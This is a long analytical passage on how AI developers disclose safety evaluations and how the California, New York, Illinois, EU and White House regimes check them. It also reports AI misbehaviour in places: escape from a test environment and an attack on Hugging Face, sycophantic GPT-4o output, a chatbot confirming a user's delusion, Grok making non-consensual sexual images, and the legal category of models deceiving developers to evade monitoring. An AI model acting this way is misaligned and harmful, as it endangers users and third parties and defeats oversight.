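The STREAM assessments are detailed but cover only three cards. *Evaluation Cards*, the tool with separate displays for researchers and policy readers, covers far more results in much less depth. By June 2026 its database held results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The paper's abstract reports 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the main text reports 101,955 and 12. These differences matter little here because the paper states the denominators for its main percentages separately.

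The researchers looked for two basic settings, the limit on output length and the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider reported on, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none.

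However, a blank field may slightly understate what the developer disclosed. The database takes its results from test logs, leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, so it might miss a setting that a developer mentions deep in a long card. Most of the benchmarks measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding, so the figures describe AI testing as a whole. The dangerous-capability tests in system cards could be better or worse.

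For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In most cases that party is an outsider, so the broader problem is that hardly anyone repeats a test, not that the public depends on developers' own word. Results that come only from the developer are most common for tests of multi-step work, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

When several organisations do report the same thing, they often disagree. In 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups where more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, but this presumably includes many pairs for which the reporters used different measures, so their scores couldn't be compared. The higher figure is a better guide to how often comparable scores disagree,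 though 181 is a small sample and the 5% cutoff doesn't account for chance.

When published scores for a model disagree, a reader can't tell an error from a difference in method without knowing the test settings and the exact model version. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and differences in set-up could explain the range. For Llama 3.2, one organisation reported 20.9% on a general-knowledge test and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

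When scores conflict, the tool's research display lists the settings that differ, and the policy display, which is the default, gives a plain warning. Neither display gives developers a grade or a pass mark, so readers have to decide how much a gap matters.

A reader who finds a gap or an error also needs somewhere to report it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, would require every evaluation report to link to a form for challenging its claims. The developer would name the team responsible for answering, publish the team's deadlines, and correct the report or test again when a challenge succeeded. This comes closer than the other standards to Bovens's idea of a forum that can ask questions, though the developer would still judge the complaint.

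### Is the tested model the one people use?

Even a perfect description of a test would not let a reader confirm that the developer tested the model it now sells. Developers often test early versions because they want results before release. OpenAI says on its external testing page that it gave outside organisations "early model checkpoints" and models with fewer safeguards. Both choices are sensible, since early access gives testers more time and fewer safeguards let them see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. But the early version may be weaker than the final one, and the model can keep changing after release. In the o3 card, OpenAI warned about this problem by explaining that o1's scores came from the latest version of o1.

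McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they tested the exact version they released and, if not, to estimate the difference in capability. This would help a lot, but readers would still be relying on the developer's word.

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) proposes a three-step way to do without it. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that the "Model 4.5" people use tomorrow might be a different model from the one they use today.

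1. The developer publishes a hash with every version it releases. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the code. The developer also runs the model so that the same input always produces the same output, which would let someone else replay a test.
2. The developer runs the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can certify which program ran in it. This produces a complete record that the developer can't edit afterwards.
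3. The developer deposits an exact copy of the model with a third party and commits in advance to a date or condition for making it public. One possible condition is that public models have already overtaken it on every risk that developers track. Anyone could then check the hash and repeat the tests.

Tang suggests that until the copy becomes public, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, to show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model.

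The proposal would make it much harder to test one model and sell another, or to leave out embarrassing parts of the record. But the full check might come years after release, when most people use newer models. The proposal's main benefit would then be to discourage cheating, because developers would know they could eventually be caught. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle allow the full check sooner, but for the largest models they would probably take a great deal of computing power.

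A hash of the model alone would be identical for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. To identify what people actually use, the hash would also have to cover the filters, the standing instructions and anything else that affects the answer. Developers change these more often than the model, sometimes to fix a safety problem within hours, and every fix would produce a new hash that matched no published test.

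### What developers have good reason to withhold

Publishing everything would be a mistake, and the people who want more disclosure generally agree. A question that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous might itself reveal hazardous information, and a model's answer certainly could. McCaslin and colleagues consider it too hazardous to publish detailed information about obtaining weapons, the critical steps of an attack, or little-known features of particular pathogens.

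Tests can also lose their value once they are public. If the questions get into the next model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Developers may also regard their methods for getting the best performance out of a model as trade secrets, or worry that attackers would copy them. Reed and colleagues offer these as possible reasons for the gaps they found, and don't claim to know the companies' actual reasons.

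Each reason justifies withholding something. Hazard justifies removing the name of a pathogen, the steps of a procedure and most sample answers, and the risk to future tests justifies keeping nearly all the questions private. But publishing one example does little damage, and a developer can black out the dangerous parts, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. Trade secrecy might cover a custom-built tool that improves the model's performance, but it is hard to see how it covers the temperature setting.

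None of the three reasons applies to the number of questions, the scoring rule, the margin of error, the human baseline or whether the tested version was the released one. A developer could publish all of these without giving much help to attackers or competitors. Lack of time is a more believable excuse, since safety teams often work to tight commercial deadlines. But when McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their standard, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the items.

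Whether developers should publish their thresholds is less clear. A developer might fear that if it published the score at which it would become concerned and later changed its mind, it would be accused of bad faith. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a precedent from export controls, in which the US government for decades published the technical limits above which its rules applied, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy is writing about the government's own reviews of AI models, but a developer could also publish its threshold and keep its test private.

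If details must stay private, STREAM allows the developer to show them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the card instead. The case for such confidential auditing is strong because a few experts who can see the questions, the answers and the full record may well find problems that thousands of readers of a redacted card would miss. But the public then has to trust the expert as well as the developer, and readers can question whether the expert had enough access and independence only if the card describes the arrangement.

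In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) list what such a description should contain: who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They also ask testers to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They scored each point from 0 to 2 in 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. As with STREAM, the scores reflect disclosure alone, so a report could get full marks on review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

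The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers had examined, 1.15 for how they had done it, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Twelve of the 20 reports included something about the testers' expertise, but only three described their background. A reader relying on someone else's check could usually find out what the testers had examined, but hardly ever who had paid them.

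## What must developers tell regulators, and what can regulators do with it?

A regulator could check much that ordinary readers of a system card can't, because a law can entitle it to private documents and let it punish false statements. In September 2025 California became the first American state to enact such a law for the most capable models, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator receives a full report on each of the most capable models, and the public may receive a summary.

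### California's SB 53

California's law is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Lima-Strong (2025) recounts in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, SB 1047 would originally have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the most advanced models "could give the public a false sense of security". After the veto, he asked researchers for recommendations, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, revised the new one to fit them more closely.

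The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a large frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

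A large developer must first publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards applied at those thresholds, third-party assessment, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides nearly all the content. For example, the framework must describe the developer's approach to third-party assessment, but the law sets no minimum for how much assessment is done.

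The developer must then follow its framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. If a developer promises to run 3,000 tests of a safeguard and runs only 2,000, it has broken its framework. It would be hard to prove that it had broken a promise of "appropriate testing". A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it.

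Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Every report must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

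These requirements are less demanding than the reporting standards that researchers have proposed. Developers must publish a summary of the results, but they don't have to report the number of questions, the scoring rule, a human baseline or the exact version tested. The law only encourages them to match the industry's best practice. They must also provide a way for people to contact them, but they don't have to reply.

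SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the transparency report to the state, so for a released model, California's officials start with the same web page as everyone else. They may not get the full text, because a developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. That would help an investigator who later obtained the original, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to hand it over routinely.

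### What California receives in private

Two kinds of document go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes.

Large developers must send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This matters because a developer may use a model for months before releasing it, and a model it never releases needs no transparency report. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The Office must restrict access to staff who need to see the summaries.

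Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
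- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind covers a near miss. If somebody stole a frontier model's weights and no one had yet been hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft.

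Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is only required to review developers' reports. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, so outsiders should learn roughly how many there were, but probably not whose models were involved.

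Regulators may also get information from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. These reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a card is wrong, since a member of the testing team may know about results the developer left out.

### False statements and penalties

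SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake in a system card is therefore usually exempt, and the state would have to investigate how the developer reached its conclusion as well as whether it was wrong.

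A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish the basic facts, report incidents and avoid false statements.

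For a company at the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for a larger company it is a smaller share. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a public finding that a developer had lied about safety might cost it much more in lost business. But a developer weighing only the fine against a delayed release would have little reason to delay.

An analysis for the California State Assembly lists late amendments that weakened the bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Developers would originally have had to publish risk assessments for models used internally, but the amendments changed these to confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill, as did a large coalition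 of civil society, labour and AI safety groups.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026. The rewrite follows California's rules on the size of model covered, the framework, the transparency report, redactions and false statements. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

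The larger difference is who receives the information. New York creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for its running costs. The office can write rules, and can consider requiring further reports or publications if it thinks they would help safety and transparency. If system cards prove too vague to be useful, New York could therefore ask for more without passing a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. Large developers must also register with the New York office and name their main owners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

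Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which has the same 72-hour deadline and also charges developers for its administration. Both states cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and both bar private lawsuits for breaches of the act. Illinois also requires the summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare different developers' claims.

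Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers' compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party to conduct one every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted originals of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

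The state authorities receive the redacted copy too. Illinois exempts any unredacted audit report held by state authorities from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected that they might sometimes obtain one, but the auditor ordinarily sees more than the regulator. The audit establishes only whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Even so, an auditor who can compare a published summary with the original could discover that the developer had left out a bad result. Neither California nor New York gives outsiders a routine way to do this.

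Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three laws in practice set a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in all three states. Federal action could end this standard. President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The European Union

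The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, through its AI Office, in August 2026.

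The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. If the developer is acting in good faith, it can submit an interim version and send the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three system cards they assessed explained what would have changed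 the developer's mind, so the AI Office should learn more on this point than the cards' readers did.

The Code requires the developer to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as" one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the material used to train the model. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose anything about training material.

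The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. These categories cover far more than California's list, and the harm doesn't have to be part of a catastrophe.

The Commission also has much stronger powers to investigate. It can demand documents, request access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine developers, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a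 company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, but the Act doesn't give ordinary users an equivalent right.

### The White House Accord, and the rules side by side

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it could still change companies' behaviour if the White House watched whether they complied.

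The table compares the main features of each arrangement. New York's begins in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

| | What the public gets | What only the regulator gets | Who can question the developer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report, possibly redacted | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The Attorney General, mainly through an investigation or lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
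| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | An office that can add reporting rules; the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same | An auditor with access to unredacted documents; the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Training-data summary; summary of the Model Report where necessary | Full Model Report; incident reports; other documents on request | The Commission, which can also demand access to the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
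| White House Accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | The company's external auditor and board committee | None in law |

California's SB 53 gives the public more information than the EU guarantees, because it requires developers to publish transparency reports. A journalist or a small business therefore probably gains more from SB 53. But the EU gives its regulator much stronger powers to find out whether a reported result is true.

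### Harms that fall outside the duties

All three state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

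This definition excludes most of the harm an ordinary person might suffer from an AI system. If 60 people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, the deaths would not be a single incident, and the chatbot's conduct would probably not fit any of the three categories. The definition also excludes biased decisions about job applicants, invasions of privacy and bad medical advice. A developer can test for these and put the results in its system card, but the three laws do not require it to.

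The ban on false statements has the same limit. OpenAI's wrong HealthBench scores for Astra were about medical answers, so SB 53's ban would not have applied even if OpenAI had published them knowing they were wrong, though other laws might have. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that at least eight states were suing OpenAI by November 2026 over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children, given dangerous medical advice and coached people towards suicide or violence.

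The legislatures had a reason for keeping the duty narrow. The California Legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. A threshold based on computing power makes some sense for bioweapons, because larger models are more likely to have the necessary knowledge. It makes much less sense for bad medical advice, which a small, cheap model can also give.

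The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, provided that they arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. But the Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers are supposed to look for others themselves, so how much they do about discrimination, for example, will depend heavily on what the AI Office demands. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply mainly to the hiring system, not to the general-purpose model behind it.

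### The case for "trust but verify"

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It leaves developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it relies on public bodies to verify their claims.

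This argument has considerable merit. If a legislature had required specific tests by law in 2023, today's models would probably pass them easily. Developers can revise their own frameworks within weeks and copy better tests from one another. Disclosure also burdens a developer much less than having to obtain a licence before every release. Weak documents are easier to notice once developers have to publish comparable ones.

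Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and think California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. They also leave several basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The law could work well or badly depending on how the state settles these questions in implementing it.

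SB 53 is much more specific about what developers must report than about how regulators can verify it. It doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a developer, test a model before release or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General can investigate under other laws, but is likely to do so only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 also lacks the third-party audits that were in SB 1047. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has come closer to verifying developers' claims by addressing who does the checking.

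### Do regulators have the staff and the tests?

Even a regulator with strong powers needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. California seems to have been short of them when SB 53 passed. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that in November 2025, less than two months before the law took effect, the Attorney General announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These plans show that the office took the problem seriously but was still at an early stage.

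Regulators could probably manage the reading. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took roughly four person-months. Reviewing ten releases a year that thoroughly would take about 40 person-months, or three to four full-time reviewers. A state the size of California could afford that, and in New York and Illinois the fees developers pay would cover it.

Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying for them, because developers want to hire the same people. For example, since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one contributor has gone to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. Such moves could give the regulator useful knowledge of the industry, but they also raise the usual worry that officials will be reluctant to upset a future employer.

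Careful reading also can't replace testing. To test a model, the regulator would need its own tests and access to the model, ideally with the safeguards removed. EU law allows for this and lets the Commission bring in outside experts if it lacks its own. Under SB 53, California's officials can test only the public version, as any customer could.

Illinois partly avoids the problem of officials lacking expertise by having developers hire auditors. But CPA Practice Advisor's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects that the state doesn't license or register these auditors and has no board that could discipline a bad one. Officials who lack the skill to judge a developer's evaluation may also find it hard to judge an auditor's work.

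### Enforcement so far

In California's most prominent action against a developer, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had investigated the incident openly.

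CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both older than SB 53. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. The older laws may be more useful here because Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

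SB 53 could still matter to a case like this one, because an Attorney General can compare the documents it requires with what a company actually did. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that the full extent of its violations remains unknown because the company has not been transparent. If he is right, nearly a year of compulsory reports had not given the state the information it needed.

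## What can users and other affected people do with a published safety evaluation?

An ordinary user can't subpoena a developer, so her evidence is limited to the published system card, if she knows about it, and what she saw on her own screen. She can stop using the product, complain or sue, but she has also accepted terms of service that the developer may later use against her. Some affected people aren't users at all. For example, a woman whose holiday photograph a stranger turns into a nude image may never have used the program that made it. She hasn't accepted the developer's terms, but she also has no account to cancel.

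Two lawsuits over the same deaths show why the difference between harm to users and harm to others matters. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate and hers are suing OpenAI separately, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI argued that the second suit duplicated the first, but in April 2026 a federal judge let both continue. He reasoned that encouraging a user to harm himself and encouraging him to harm someone else are separate questions. Similarly, a developer's safety tests can show that its chatbot responds well to suicidal users without revealing much about the danger to their relatives.

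### GPT-4o and emotional reliance

OpenAI recognised early, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), that people might become attached to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign but wanted to study the effects over longer periods. It suggested that such bonds might help lonely people but harm healthy relationships, and that a model which remembered personal details could make people dependent on it.

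However, OpenAI gave no measurement of emotional reliance. For the same card, it ran 22 tests of medical knowledge and surveyed more than 3,800 people to see whether the model's voice could change their political opinions. A reader could learn that OpenAI had considered the risk of emotional reliance, but not how large that risk was.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that none of its pre-release tests had tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance,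 but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Their approval was weak evidence of safety, since people often like being flattered, and OpenAI believes that training on users' thumbs-up ratings contributed to the problem.

Reading the system card more carefully wouldn't have helped anyone here, because OpenAI publishes cards for big launches and this was an update to a model that had already been updated several times. OpenAI conceded that even its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce subtle updates in future, explain their known limitations, and treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block a release.

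OpenAI later began to measure what it had missed. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced separate tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT had been using since August complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in only 50.7% of its answers, and with its policy on mental health in only 27.3%. An updated model scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

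The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different cases, would still have scored better. OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Still, it published a very poor score for a model that people had been using for weeks, though it had no legal duty to do so.

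OpenAI made these tests part of its standard pre-release review, starting with GPT-5.1. By the time of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company was simulating long conversations with difficult users. On emotional reliance, 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages complied with the policy, compared with 99.5% of its predecessor's. OpenAI says the drop wasn't statistically significant and that it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users.

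A parent reading "96.3%" would probably feel reassured, but the figure counts single messages. If every message had the same independent chance of complying, the share of 20-message conversations with at least one bad message would be

$$1 - 0.963^{20} \approx 0.53,$$

compared with about 10% for the older model. The true shares are probably lower, because bad messages tend to come in clusters, and the simulated users were trying to cause trouble. But the card doesn't give the length of the conversations alongside the scores, so a reader can't work out how many of them went wrong.

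OpenAI also decides what counts as a failure. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the corresponding tests for another model in the series measure only whether it broke OpenAI's policy, which may differ from whether the user was better or worse off. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) raise the broader problem that nobody knows how closely small simulated test sets resemble real conversations with chatbots about mental health. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is reasonable, and OpenAI itself plans to investigate why its simulations and its trials with users gave different results.

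The GPT-6 Astra card covers teenagers in more detail. OpenAI tested the model in six areas for users under 18, including emotional reliance, self-harm and eating disorders, and reports improvements in all six. Parents have much more to read than they did in 2024, but all of it comes from OpenAI.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let all users of its chatbot Grok generate and edit images, including photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined the next 11 days and estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on the social network X in that time, including more than 20,000 that appeared to show children. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports these figures from a lawsuit that cites the study.

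xAI had published model cards for Grok 4 in August 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. They dealt with the language model, including whether it refused harmful requests, whether it was honest, and what it knew about biological and chemical weapons. Both came out before the December launch, so neither could report how the image editor behaved once everyone could use it, and xAI doesn't appear to have published a separate evaluation of that tool beforehand. Someone who had read both cards would have had no warning that a stranger could use Grok to undress her, and could have done little about it if she had.

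Regulators acted within days, mostly under laws on online platforms and personal data. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists the early responses. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened a formal investigation by 12 January, and the country's data-protection regulator asked X and xAI to explain their safeguards. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

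The Commission opened its own formal investigation later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires X to assess the risks of Grok's functions and send the Commission a report, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches (IO+, *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta also began an investigation. He told Reuters that ending a practice doesn't excuse a company for what it has already done, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports.

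xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers in January and announced new restrictions on editing pictures of real people. In February, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when a user told it that the person shown had not consented.

Two Dutch organisations challenged xAI's safety claims: Offlimits, which works on online sexual abuse, and Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a victim-support fund. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly, so on 4 February it sent X and xAI a formal notice demanding that they stop Grok from producing sexual abuse material. On 9 March the companies replied that Grok could no longer produce it. That same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person, and Grok made a sexualised video of that person without checking for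 consent.

The Amsterdam District Court decided that the video cast reasonable doubt on the companies' assurances. On 26 March it ordered them to stop, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that disobeyed. xAI had argued that it couldn't guarantee perfect safeguards, which is technically fair, but the court noticed that this was inconsistent with xAI's claim that generating child sexual abuse material was now impossible. The court also rejected the argument that only the users who typed the requests were responsible.

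The ruling came 50 days after the formal notice. It also required xAI to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied, or pay the same daily penalty. Offlimits got everything in Bovens's definition of accountability, including an explanation, a judgement and the threat of a sanction, without using a system card. But it needed lawyers, specialist staff and a national law that already prohibited the images. xAI's claim was also absolute, so a single counterexample was enough to defeat it. If xAI had claimed only that its safeguards worked 99% of the time, one video would have proved very little.

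### What the law offers each group

Consumer-protection law is the most direct way to challenge a misleading safety claim. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer-protection statutes (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). Virginia alleges, among other things, that X misled people about the January restrictions, because Grok's separate app and website could still produce sexualized images. The company replies that it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways round them. Virginia is seeking a court order, the profits from the alleged conduct and a penalty for each wilful violation.

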